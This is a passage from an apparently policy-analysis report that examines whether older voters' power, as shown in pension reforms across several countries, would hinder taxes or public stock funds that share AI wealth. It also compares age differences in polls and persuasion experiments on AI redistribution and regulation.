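The strongest claims about older voters' power concern what governments do. Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, calls the United States a gerontocracy in *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* (The New York Times, 2026). He cites, among other evidence, the old age of politicians and campaign donors, the older electorates in primaries and local elections, and federal spending of six or seven dollars on older people for every dollar on children. He wants age limits for politicians, mandatory retirement in some white-collar jobs, and a tax on older homeowners that rises the longer they stay in their homes. He also wants more public money for long-term care, arguing that fear of its cost makes older people cling to their savings.

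Vlandas also argues that a government that relies on older voters can survive a weak economy, because recessions hurt pensioners less than workers. He calls the result "gerontonomia", an economy that serves the old and stagnates. In a study of 65 elections in more than 25 countries, Vlandas and Abel Bojar found that pensioners punished governments for high inflation but not for high unemployment. Weak stock markets made no clear difference to their votes, which suggests that a government might not lose many older votes over an AI tax that lowered share prices. But the study covers parliamentary elections, mostly in countries where pensioners own far fewer shares than in the United States, so American retirees may well react differently.

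Alexander-Shaw, replying to Vlandas, denies that economic policy simply follows from the age of the electorate. Six in ten Britons over 65 still name the economy as an important problem. Businesses and investors also wanted low inflation and independent central banks, for their own reasons. And parties and newspapers help shape what people see as their interests. Alexander-Shaw concedes that older Britons can defeat a policy when a single issue unites them, as in 2017, and that financial security may make them more tolerant of a weak economy.

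Spending data support Alexander-Shaw's caution. Countries with older populations spend more on pensions in total, but Vlandas and colleagues cite research showing that these countries are less generous to each pensioner. Norwegian municipalities with more old people likewise spend less on care for each of them. If older voters could dictate budgets, one would expect each older person to receive more. Most of the extra spending seems to come from more people being entitled to a pension. Governments may also have to respond to the young. Hopkin and McNeil, in *Anti-System Politics, Welfare States, and the New Age Divide*, find that where welfare policy favors older generations and people with secure jobs, the young are more likely than the old to vote for parties that reject the political system.

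Moyn is right that older Americans have more than their share of votes, but this gives them control only when they agree. They agree most in low-turnout local contests over property taxes, which they pay directly. At the national level, Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that five Swiss referendums since 2004 would have gone the other way if the population had kept its 1981 age structure.

### Which issues divide voters by age

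Voters divide by age when a policy sets an age limit, such as a retirement age, or when retired people pay for something they can no longer use. They also divide by age on environmental policy, perhaps because its benefits arrive late. In the Swiss data, votes on progressive taxation, overall public spending, the state pension and education budgets show no clear pattern by age, although opinion surveys elsewhere find an age gap on education. A tax on large AI fortunes that funded equal payments to every resident would have no age limit, so it would be more likely to divide voters by party and wealth, unless its opponents persuaded retirees that it would fall on their homes or savings.

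## What do pension reforms show about the power of older voters to block change?

Governments have tried for decades to slow the growth of pension spending. The record only partly supports the claim, common among commentators, that older voters are to blame when these efforts fail. Retired people have rarely led the resistance. The clearest exception is Britain, where they helped defeat a cut to a heating payment in 2024 and 2025. More often, governments left existing pensions alone, and the resistance came from people still at work or from voters of all ages.

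### France: workers resisted and retirees lost nothing

In January 2023 the French government proposed raising the minimum pension age from 62 to 64, three months at a time, starting that September. People who had already retired would lose nothing. Under the full increase, a worker who had expected €1,500 a month from age 62 would have to work two more years and would receive €36,000 less in pension payments.

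Polls in early 2023 found around two thirds of adults against the reform. Opposition was strongest among people of working age, while retirees, who had voted heavily for President Emmanuel Macron in 2022, were roughly evenly split. Unions called strikes, and the Interior Ministry counted about 1.3 million marchers on one day in March. Macron had no majority in the National Assembly, so the government used a constitutional rule that lets a bill pass without a vote unless legislators bring the government down. Legislators tried to do so but fell nine votes short, and the bill passed.

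The law lasted two years. In October 2025 a later prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, offered to suspend the reform because his government needed Socialist support to survive. Parliament agreed in December. The suspension runs from September 2026 to early 2028, according to Lilley's *Who is affected by France's pension reform suspension* (2026), which leaves the reform's future to whoever wins the 2027 presidential election. About 3.5 million people born between 1964 and 1968 can retire an average of three months earlier, according to Aqui's *Suspension réforme retraites*. The head of the national pension fund expects nearly 70,000 additional retirements in 2026, and RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) puts the extra cost at €3.3 billion.

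French legislators were just as careful with people who had already retired. The government wanted to freeze pensions in 2026, but Parliament refused, and basic pensions rose by 0.9 percent in January. That July, the official committee that monitors the pension system recommended no further increases until 2030, according to RTL's *Les pensions de retraite gelées jusqu'à 2030 ?* (2026). With inflation at 2 percent, four years without an increase would cut the purchasing power of current retirees' pensions by nearly 8 percent, whereas the higher pension age does not affect them directly.

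Pensions are now a main issue in France's presidential campaign. *France 2027 debate reveals sharp divides on pensions* (Topalidou, 2026) describes seven candidates with different positions. The main candidates disagree over whether to raise or lower the pension age and whether to add funded pensions (Jacquot, 2026, *Reculer ou avancer l’âge légal, avec ou sans capitalisation*). Marine Le Pen promises earlier retirement for many people and a fund that would pay an average of €70,000 at retirement to those who start work in 2028 (The Jerusalem Post, *France's Le Pen promises earlier retirement for many if she wins election*). If such a fund bought shares, it would give French workers a stake in company profits that most of them now lack.

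### Britain: a small cut failed and a larger one polled well

In July 2024, less than four weeks after Labour won a general election, the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, restricted the Winter Fuel Payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits. Almost every pensioner household had received it since 1997, most recently £200 or £300 a year. Up to 7 million families lost it that winter, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Cold comfort*, which also says that pensioners are on average far better off than in the past. The Treasury expected to save £1.4 billion in the first year, according to Age UK's *Parliamentary Briefing* (2024), which argues against the cut.

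*Polling on Winter Fuel Payment* (Surmon, 2024) reports that in a September 2024 survey of 4,000 people over 65, 98 percent had heard of the Winter Fuel Payment plan and 79 percent opposed it, most of them strongly. Even among those who had just voted Labour, 60 percent were against it. Age UK, a charity for older people, collected more than 503,000 signatures on a petition. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's net approval rating among over-65s fell to minus 38, according to HuffPost UK's *Keir Starmer's Approval Rating Among OAPs Has Plummeted*.

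But many younger people also opposed the cut. A poll for the Liberal Democrats, reported by the radio station LBC (de Wolfe, 2024), found that 78 percent of people aged 55 and over and 59 percent of all adults opposed it. If the older group made up two fifths of the sample, about 46 percent of younger adults were opposed. Labour also had few older voters to lose, since it had won only about a fifth of those aged 70 and over in 2024. The damage to Labour spread beyond older voters because many people who would never have received the payment also thought the cut was wrong.

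In June 2025 the government restored the winter fuel payment to pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, about three quarters of all pensioners. A looser means test had been the most popular option in a YouGov poll the month before. The Independent's *One third of people back restoring winter fuel payments to all pensioners* reports that 44 percent favored it, 33 percent wanted to pay everyone again and 7 percent wanted to keep the cut as it stood. Better-off pensioners still lost the payment, and LCP, a pensions consultancy, expects over 100,000 more people to lose it as their pensions rise above the frozen threshold.

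Burnham, Starmer's successor, has since proposed a much larger change, to the triple lock itself. Britain's official forecaster had estimated that the triple lock would cost £15.5 billion a year by 2030, three times the original estimate, according to the BBC's *UK's pension triple lock to cost three times more*. In September 2026 Burnham announced that from April 2030 the state pension will rise each year by inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is higher, and by more only when it would otherwise lose value relative to earnings. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham sets out plans for a new National Care* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) estimates savings of £15 billion a year by the end of the 2030s and £50 billion by 2050. The money would go toward free personal care for older people, such as help with washing and eating.

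The change removes a quirk that lets pensioners gain twice from one burst of inflation. Suppose prices rise by 10 percent one year and wages by only 5, and the next year prices rise by 2 percent while wages catch up by rising 7 percent. Under the present rule, a £10,000 pension goes up by 10 percent and then by 7, to £11,770. Under the new one, it goes up by 10 percent and then by 2.5, to £11,275. The pension still grows slightly more than wages over the two years, but the pensioner gets £495 a year less than under the present rule, and the gap remains in later years.

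That loss is larger than a winter fuel payment, yet the early polls were favorable. YouGov's *Britons support changing triple lock to fund care service* found 48 percent in favor of the change and 28 percent against. The wording in YouGov's *Andy Burnham has announced he plans to change the triple lock* (2026) mentioned the care service but left out the remaining link to earnings, which made the plan sound harsher than it is. Survation's *Where will the public land on Andy Burnham’s Triple Lock changes* (2026) found 64 percent in favor and 15 percent against. Supporters also outnumbered opponents among people aged 55 to 64 and among those 65 and over. Survation first showed respondents clips of Burnham explaining the plan, so its figures probably overstate support.

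Support varied widely by party. YouGov found that 66 percent of Labour voters backed the plan, but only 37 percent of Conservatives and 27 percent of those who support Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Opposition also came from the left. The Green leader, Zack Polanski, accused the government of "going after pensioners" and called for taxes on the rich instead (Jarvis, 2026, *‘Tax the rich’*). These polls date from the day of the speech or shortly after, and a general election is due before the change starts. Burnham's plan has yet to face that campaign, which will be its hardest test. The Conservatives' care proposal in 2017 collapsed only after a campaign had begun.

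The same government continued to favor pensioners in smaller ways. Its October 2026 Budget exempted anyone over the state pension age from income tax if their income is no more than the full state pension of £13,036. A worker with that income pays about £93 in income tax and £37 in National Insurance, according to *You Can Certainly Tell Pensioners Vote* (Thompson, 2026).

### Switzerland and Germany: more for pensioners

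Swiss citizens voted on two pension proposals on the same day in March 2024. The trade unions wanted a thirteenth monthly payment each year, which raises the state pension by about 8 percent, and 58 percent of voters approved it. The youth wing of the Liberals wanted to raise the pension age from 65 to 66 and then link it to life expectancy, and 75 percent rejected it.

Older voters may have decided the vote on the extra payment. In a survey afterward, nearly four in five people over 65 supported it, compared with about two in five of those under 35. If the over-65s cast 30 percent of the votes, everyone else split almost evenly. Older voters didn't decide the vote on the pension age. Even if all of them voted no, more than 60 percent of younger voters, who would have had to work longer, must have too.

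The unions' proposal did not specify who would pay for the extra pension, which costs more than 4 billion francs a year. The first payment is due in December 2026, after a long dispute in parliament over whether to raise payroll contributions or value-added tax. But Swiss voters sometimes accept less generous pensions. In 2022, just over half agreed to raise women's pension age from 64 to 65, with compensation for women close to retirement.

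In Germany, younger politicians tried to block a pension law. In 2025, the coalition of conservatives and Social Democrats proposed to guarantee until 2031 that a standard pension, earned by 45 years of work at average pay, would not fall below 48 percent of average wages. Eighteen young conservative legislators, known as the Young Group, objected that the law would also keep pensions higher after 2031, which would cost around €120 billion by 2040. The coalition had a majority of only 12 seats, so the group could have defeated the law.

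The rebels' own leaders put heavy pressure on them and offered a commission on pensions after 2031. The Left, an opposition party that wanted higher pensions, then announced that it would abstain, so the rebels' votes were no longer decisive. The law passed in December 2025 with 319 votes, three more than an absolute majority of the chamber, and took effect in January 2026. Older Germans had not needed to march or sign petitions, because the conservatives rely on them heavily at elections and the Social Democrats had made the guarantee a condition of governing.

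### Sweden, Denmark and South Korea: reforms that passed

Sweden replaced its pension system in the 1990s. Five parties with more than four fifths of the seats in parliament agreed on the outline in 1994 and passed the main laws in 1998. They negotiated in a small group that left out unions and pensioners' organizations. In the new system, most of a worker's contributions pay for current pensions and are recorded in a notional account, which holds no money but earns interest at the rate of wage growth. At retirement, the pension agency converts the balance into a yearly pension based on the life expectancy of the worker's generation. A smaller part of the contributions goes into investment funds.

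People born before 1938 stayed in the old system. Those born from 1938 to 1953 received a mixture, with the new system counting for more in each later birth year, and people born in 1954 or later were entirely in the new one. The reform still affected existing pensioners, because an automatic rule slows the growth of all pensions when the system's obligations exceed its assets. After the financial crisis, the rule cut pensions in 2010, an election year. The parties kept the rule, but the government lowered pensioners' taxes so that they would not bear the full loss.

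Denmark has linked its pension age to life expectancy since a broad agreement in 2006. Parliament votes on the next step every five years and normally gives 15 years' notice. In May 2025 it voted by 81 to 21 to raise the age to 70 in 2040 for people born after 1970, so nobody over 54 at the time stood to lose from the change. Unions protested on behalf of people in physical jobs, and Mette Frederiksen, the prime minister, had already said the age should not keep rising automatically.

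South Korea's two main parties rarely agree, but in March 2025 they passed a pension law by 193 votes to 40, with 44 abstentions. It raises contributions from 9 to 13 percent of pay, by half a percentage point a year from 2026 to 2033, and slightly increases future pensions. Retirees pay none of the extra contributions, while a 55-year-old will pay them for about five years and a 25-year-old for more than thirty.

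In 2024 the government proposed that contributions rise faster for people in their fifties than for people in their twenties, but the final law dropped the idea. Eight legislators in their thirties and forties, from both main parties and a smaller one, held a joint press conference to complain that the young would pay for a deal between their elders. Polls found the strongest opposition among people in their twenties and thirties. The law still took effect in January 2026.

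### Why some reforms last

| Reform | Who loses | Notice before the first losses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, pension age of 64 | Workers | 8 months | Suspended until early 2028 |
| Britain, winter fuel cut | Most pensioners | 4 months | Mostly reversed |
| Britain, triple lock change | Present and future pensioners | 3½ years | Planned for 2030 |
| Sweden, new pension system | Mainly people born after 1937 | Several years | In force |
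| Denmark, pension age of 70 | People born after 1970 | 15 years | Law passed, starts in 2040 |
| South Korea, higher contributions | Workers | 9 months, then yearly steps | In force |

Exempting current recipients was not enough to save the French reform. The exemption seems to have reduced opposition among retirees, but left the whole loss with workers, some of whom were months from retiring. Denmark also exempted current retirees and raised the retirement age much further, but told people 15 years in advance. Few 40-year-olds have firm plans for the year they turn 69. South Korea gave little notice, but its first contribution increase was only half a percent of pay, and employers cover half of that for their staff.

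The visibility of a loss also mattered more than its size. The winter fuel cut was easy to understand, arrived with the cold weather and took the same recognizable payment from millions of people. The triple lock change would save ten times as much by the end of the 2030s, but no pensioner will see a payment disappear. To notice the loss, they would have to compare their pension with what the repealed rule would have given them.

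Organized groups can make a loss visible, and not all of them represent the old. Age UK did this for British pensioners, but trade unions, whose members are mostly still employed, organized the French marches and brought about the Swiss pension increase. Sweden's negotiators kept such groups out of the talks until the parties had committed themselves.

Agreement between rival parties then protects a reform after it passes. In Sweden and South Korea, angry voters had no large opposition party that promised to undo the law. In France, nearly every opposition party promised to undo it, and the bill had passed the Senate but never won a vote in the National Assembly. But cross-party agreement may partly reflect voters' existing acceptance that something must change, which many Swedes had reached during the economic crisis of the early 1990s. There are too few cases to tell how much the agreements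 achieved on their own.

These cases do not show that older voters can usually block a reform that everyone else wants. Much of the public agreed with them on winter fuel, and young and middle-aged people opposed the changes to the French and Swiss pension ages. Older voters' influence is easier to see in what governments avoid proposing. Except in Britain, politicians rarely touched pensions that people were already receiving. Fear of older voters is one likely reason, but sparing these pensions is also arguably fair, since an 80-year-old cannot go back to work to make up for a cut.

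### Is a tax on AI capital like a pension cut?

A pension reform usually takes a promised benefit from a large number of people. A tax on AI capital could instead take money from a small number of owners and pay a dividend to every resident. Most older voters would then have no loss to resist. If Britons would defend a £200 heating payment this fiercely, they would probably also defend a yearly dividend of the same size once they had received it for a few years.

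Getting that far is difficult, because people seem to fight harder for a payment they already have than for one a politician promises. In autumn 2025, the French Socialists wanted both the suspension of the pension reform and a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on fortunes above €100 million. They got the suspension, which helped millions of workers keep something they had expected. The National Assembly voted down the tax, which would have fallen on perhaps a couple of thousand households. It was blocked by legislators of the center and right, with strong support from business, and not by older voters.

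Polanski's response to Burnham suggests that pensioners could even come to support a tax on capital. A politician who wants to protect pensions has to find the money, and taxing large fortunes is an obvious way to do it.

A tax that falls on few people can still provoke an outcry if it singles out the old. Only about one in nine British people over 65 still works, and few of those who do earn enough to pay Ansell's proposed 2 percent surcharge. Critics nevertheless accused Ansell of being out of touch and of never having held a private-sector job. The same paper proposed replacing two property taxes with an annual charge of 0.65 percent of a home's value, which would have affected far more retirees and much more money, but it was the surcharge that caused the outcry. The surcharge would have closed only part of the wide gap between what retirees and young graduates keep of additional income.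 At an income of £70,000, a retiree keeps 60 pence of an extra pound and a young graduate with a student loan keeps 49, according to IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026).

According to IPPR's summary, Ansell's paper blames the press for amplifying the losers from any tax rise. The British press gave similar treatment to a German proposal for a 10 percent levy on retirement income above about €1,000 a month, which would cut the incomes of the richest fifth of pensioner households by 3 to 4 percent. GB News' headline, *Pension proposal could slap boomers with 10% levy on retirement savings*, presented a levy on the income of a minority as one on the savings of a whole generation. Neither episode shows what most pensioners thought. Burnham's plan polled well even though it would cost pensioners far more than Ansell's.

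An AI tax would resemble a pension cut much more closely if it reached retirement accounts. The corporate tax increase considered earlier would cost an American with $100,000 in shares about $8,900. A British pensioner who lost winter fuel payments would lose less than half of that, even over 15 years. But the American's loss would look like an ordinary bad month on the stock market, and many shareholders would not connect it with the tax unless somebody told them. Opponents of a tax have a strong incentive to do so, as the 2026 campaign in California showed.

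Governments could try to prevent this with the tactics that worked for pensions, but not all of them would suit a tax on shares. Exempting current retirees from a pension reform costs money for only one generation. Exempting people over 70 from a tax on shares would cost money indefinitely, because more people turn 70 every year, and it would leave a large part of American households' shares untaxed. It would also encourage families to put their shares in a grandparent's name. Exempting retirement accounts, or everyone's holdings up to a certain value, would protect most older voters at a much lower cost.

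Delaying the tax would work even less well. A Danish retiree loses nothing from a higher pension age in 2040, but share prices fall as soon as investors expect a future tax. In the earlier illustration, a permanent 10 percent tax on share returns lowered prices by 10 percent if it began at once. If the government announced the same tax now but started it in 15 years, prices would immediately fall by 4.7 percent if profits did not grow and by 7.4 percent if they grew by 3 percent a year. A retiree with 15 years left to live would take that loss on any shares they sold and would not live to receive the first dividend.

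## What do people of different ages say about sharing AI wealth?

In a June 2026 poll, most Americans aged 65 and over favored moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, though younger people favored it by a wider margin. Few other polls on sharing AI wealth have published results by age. Pollsters also rarely tell respondents what a policy would cost them, so the results are a better guide to how many people like an idea than to how many would vote for it.

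### Half of the companies' stock

The polling company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about a proposed law that would make AI companies hand over 50 percent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create such a fund the same month. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that "a Senator" had proposed the law, and the other half read the same sentence with Sanders's name in it. Support was 69 percent without the name and 64 percent with it.

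| Age | Support, no name | Strongly oppose, no name | Support, Sanders named | Strongly oppose, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 81% | 4% | 69% | 6% |
| 30 to 49 | 69% | 10% | 69% | 11% |
| 50 to 64 | 66% | 15% | 61% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 62% | 17% | 57% | 23% |

Each percentage in the table comes from roughly 200 people, so it could be off by about 8 points. The 19-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups in the version without a name is too large to be sampling error. The 12-point gap in the version that names Sanders is borderline, as is the 5-point effect of his name on the whole sample.

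People under 30 account for much of the age gap. Without the name, the gap between people in their thirties and forties and those over 65 is only 7 points. Strength of feeling varies more. Among the under-30s, nearly six times as many people strongly supported the transfer as strongly opposed it, while among the over-65s the two groups were about equal. A single survey can't show whether today's under-30s will stay as enthusiastic as they age.

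Party divided people slightly more than age did. When Sanders's name was not mentioned, 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans supported the transfer, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). When it was, Republican support fell to 48 percent. Older Americans are more likely to be Republicans, but this explains little of the 19-point age gap. If the proportion of Republicans were 15 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, party would account for only about 3 of those points.

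Older people's shareholdings are another possible explanation. Verasight found similar support at all income levels, which counts against it slightly, but income is a poor guide to a retiree's wealth. Verasight didn't ask about share ownership in any of its 17 questions, so the survey can't show whether the half of over-75s who own no stock were keener on the transfer than the half who do.

Accounting for the age of the electorate would hardly have changed the result. People over 65 made up a larger share of voters in 2024 than of adults, but weighting them by their share of the vote lowers support for the version without a name by only about half a point. Low turnout among people under 30 would lower it a little more. If people had voted as they answered, the transfer could have passed even with every older voter against it, because about 71 percent of younger adults were in favor.

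### Cash, shares or a chance to invest

In *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, Just Capital, a nonprofit that ranks American companies on their treatment of workers and the public, reports that 65 percent of Americans think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Agreement was 78 to 80 percent among people aged 25 to 44. The newsletter that announced these results doesn't give a figure for older people, the sample size or the exact wording. But people aged 25 to 44 are about a third of American adults, so agreement among everyone else must have averaged about 58 percent.

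Nearly every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned instead toward public ownership stakes, transfers of shares, and investment in retraining and AI safety. Their preference makes financial sense because they have more years to collect a growing industry's returns. This could also explain why the stock transfer in Verasight's poll appealed most to young people, but neither organization asked respondents for their reasons.

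Older people were the most supportive group when the question was about investing. Nearly 78 percent of people aged 65 and over supported giving ordinary investors more access to AI companies, compared with 55 percent of Generation Z, according to InvestmentNews' *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains*. This reverses the age pattern in Verasight's poll. Wider access takes nothing from existing shareholders and is most useful to people who already have savings to invest. "Sharing the gains from AI" can evidently mean different things to retirees who have investments and young people who don't.

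The word "government" also seems to affect people's answers. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026) reported that almost half of Americans think it is a bad idea for the government to take partial ownership of American companies. The figure apparently comes from CNBC's All-America poll, which Opinion Today (2026) listed on the same day under a headline calling voters "wary" of government ownership. Verasight had asked about a fund owned by the public, which sounds less like state control even though the government would presumably have to set it up. Some Democrats who like the idea of a public fund may also have objected to government ownership because the Trump administration was the one taking stakes in companies. Neither report breaks the result down by age.

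### Taxes on AI companies

YouGov found that 47 percent of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI, 20 percent would oppose it, and a third took neither side. YouGov's article gives results by party but not by age. Support was between 55 and 58 percent among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, 38 percent among Conservative voters, and 34 percent among Reform UK voters. Conservative voters are older than average, so support is probably lower among older Britons too, although more Conservative voters supported the tax than opposed it.

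Support was slightly higher for a tax with a stated purpose. In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Opinium for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 53 percent backed a tax on companies to pay for retraining, according to the university's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*.

In the United States, support also depended on what the money would pay for. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund different programs. Support was 74 percent for job training, 74 percent for a job creation program, 70 percent for more generous unemployment insurance and 59 percent for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The organization's announcement gives no results by age. The ranking is a problem for anyone who hopes to win over retirees, because the basic income is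 the least popular of the four programs and the only one that would pay most of them anything.

There are signs that older people particularly dislike unconditional payments. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization that studies how the public can help govern AI, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries for *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Participants explained their views on guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes, then rated one another's explanations. One wrote that many people with a guaranteed income would just drink, take drugs, eat and sleep, and 79 percent of raters aged 56 to 65 agreed. This evidence is weak because two thirds of the participants were under 35, so the older group was small, and because the organization picked out this comment for how sharply it divided people.

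Answers in the same survey varied with the question. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of participants chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent chose direct cash payments to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them.

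Participants also gave reasons for sharing AI's benefits, which could affect whether retirees would receive anything. Forty-six percent said AI is built on shared human knowledge, a reason that would entitle an 80-year-old to a share as much as anyone else. Thirty-two percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, which would go to displaced workers and leave out most pensioners.

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a second poll, of 1,000 adults from June 3 to 8, which asked people to check all of the seven ideas they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt. A tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans came first, but only 39.9 percent checked it, a much lower figure than the one for AI stock. Free retraining followed with 37.3 percent, easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3 percent, and an end to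 tax breaks for data centers with 35.9 percent. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

Respondents checked two ideas on average, so many who left the dividend unchecked may still like it. The 39.9 percent is closer to the share who would choose a dividend without prompting, and the 69 percent in the other poll is closer to the share who would accept one if someone else proposed it. Voters in a referendum accept or reject a single proposal, while a party writing its platform has to choose among several. Verasight did not publish this result by age.

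### Older people and AI regulation

Older Americans are more eager than the young to see AI regulated, at least on some measures. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports gaps of 15 and 22 points between the youngest and oldest voters in a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from May 15 to 18. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in both the spring and summer of 2026, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

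| View | Source | 18 to 29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI is extremely or very urgent | Balara | 69% | 84% |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation | Balara | 66% | 88% |
| Strongly support making companies publish safety test results | Verasight | 47% | 63% |
| Strongly support letting the government block risky AI systems | Verasight | 41% | 52% |
| Government has done too little (spring) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 70% | 73% |
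| Government has done too little (summer) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 74% | 70% |
| Support moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | Verasight | 81% | 62% |

The Annenberg figures show no consistent difference between the youngest and the oldest. In both waves, people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to want more regulation. Older people seem to feel more strongly that regulation is important, but they are no more likely than the young to think there is too little of it now.

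In the same survey, older people were more likely than younger people to support the safety tests and blocking listed in the table, but less likely to support the stock transfer in the last row. Older people who want the government to control AI companies may still not want it to redistribute the companies' value.

Older people's worries may explain this. In Verasight's survey, 59 percent of the over-65s were very concerned that AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 34 percent of the under-30s. The gap was almost as large for AI systems that humans can no longer control, at 56 to 34 percent, but the two groups hardly differed on job losses, at 47 and 44 percent. Testing and licensing rules address the dangers that trouble older people most, while a tax that pays a dividend mainly addresses lost income.

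Retirees also have less at stake personally. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 8 percent of people aged 65 and over worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. Nearly three quarters of the older group weren't working. Older people were less gloomy about AI in general. In the summer, 30 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 47 percent of those under 30.

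Older people also think somewhat better of AI companies. According to Verasight, 32 percent of the over-65s believe the companies do more good than harm, compared with 21 percent of the under-30s. Only 20 percent of the oldest group said AI companies had made their personal finances worse, while 30 percent of the youngest did. Some of the support for taking half of the companies' stock may come from resentment, which older people appear to feel less.

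### Experiments on persuasion

Polls record what people think before anyone has tried to change their minds. Experiments give some idea of how a campaign might change those opinions, because researchers show different information to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers.

In the largest experiment so far, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). About 3,300 read no political message. The others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Respondents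 had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, chose the policies they liked from a list of nine, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions matching the three statements. Of those who had read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these figures, in percentage points.

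| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

One of the nine policies was to tax firms that use robots as if the robots were workers. People who read the pessimistic statement were clearly more likely to choose this tax than people who read the optimistic one. Support for redistribution, a category that included a universal income and higher unemployment benefits, rose slightly, and by about the same amount, after each of the three statements, so it seems that reading about AI increased support regardless of what the politician said.

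When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. About 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent did so when the survey offered them a link.

The main age difference is in polarization, which the researchers measured by how often people preferred the optimistic or pessimistic petition to the balanced one. The statements moved the sample as a whole toward the balanced petition but increased polarization among people over 65. Older voters might therefore split more sharply than others if parties began to campaign on AI, though choosing a petition in an online survey is very different from voting. The fieldwork is also two years old, and both the technology and the public debate about it have changed a great deal since.

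In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing a core task of their own occupation. The videos affected workers' support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Campaigners can't use this approach on people who have already retired, so they would have to appeal to retirees' concern for other people's jobs or to the effect of lower wages on pensions.

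People seem to find inequality a little less acceptable when AI causes it. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) asked 750 people to choose between ways of distributing income. The initial differences in income came from the use of AI in some scenarios but not in others. People chose modestly more equal distributions when AI was responsible, but Vesely and Amaris do not think this calls for a fundamental change in redistributive policy. Their summary reports no results by age.

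*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), the experiment closest to the subject of AI capital income, is a plan registered by two Cornell University economists to survey 1,500 people in June 2026. Just before the questions on taxing capital, half of the participants would read that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centers, and that richer households own most of these assets. Comparing the two halves should show whether this information makes people more willing to tax capital. The registry contains no results so far, and even when they appear, they may reveal little about older people. If a fifth of the participants are over 65, each half will include about 150 of them, and the information would have to change their support by about 11 points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

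### Why support might fall in a real vote

Verasight's question about AI stock had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side. Older people probably had to do this more often. On two other questions in the same survey, about who should settle safety disputes and why AI companies propose regulations, 35 to 38 percent of over-65s said they were unsure, compared with 22 to 24 percent of under-30s. Some of the 62 percent of older people who supported the transfer may have had no firm view of it.

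A poll's sponsor can also matter. The New Republic reported on a poll that asked 2,511 working-class voters about AI, including whether to tax large corporations that replace workers with it. Working Families Power, an advocacy group allied with a left-wing party, paid for the poll. Such a group may survey people fairly, but it decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and it has little reason to ask how many supporters would change their minds if the tax lowered the value of their pensions.

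Polls on AI taxes seldom mention that possibility. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* notes that redistribution usually polls better in the abstract than in detail, and lists objections that respondents did not hear, such as the risk that investors would move AI development abroad. The cost to savers is easier to estimate. If all AI-linked companies had to give up half of their stock without payment, the 65-year-old saver described earlier, who has about $26,000 in them, would lose roughly $13,000. Sanders's bill covers fewer companies, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a question that mentioned any loss would probably get less support.

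The survey on education spending in eight European countries gives a rough idea of how much older Americans' support for the stock transfer might fall if the question mentioned a cost. In that survey, mentioning higher taxes cut support among people aged 65 and over by 15 points. The same drop would take older Americans' support from 62 to 47 percent. The comparison is loose because respondents in Europe probably pictured a tax on themselves, while many older Americans own no shares that could lose value.

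None of these polls followed a campaign in which both sides had spent money. The closest test was naming Sanders as the sponsor, which told people which side the proposal came from. Support fell by 5 points among older people, remaining above half, and by 12 points among the under-30s. An opposition campaign would go much further. It could tell retirees repeatedly, up to election day, that the policy would cost them part of their savings. The effect of that message would then have less time to fade than it had in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

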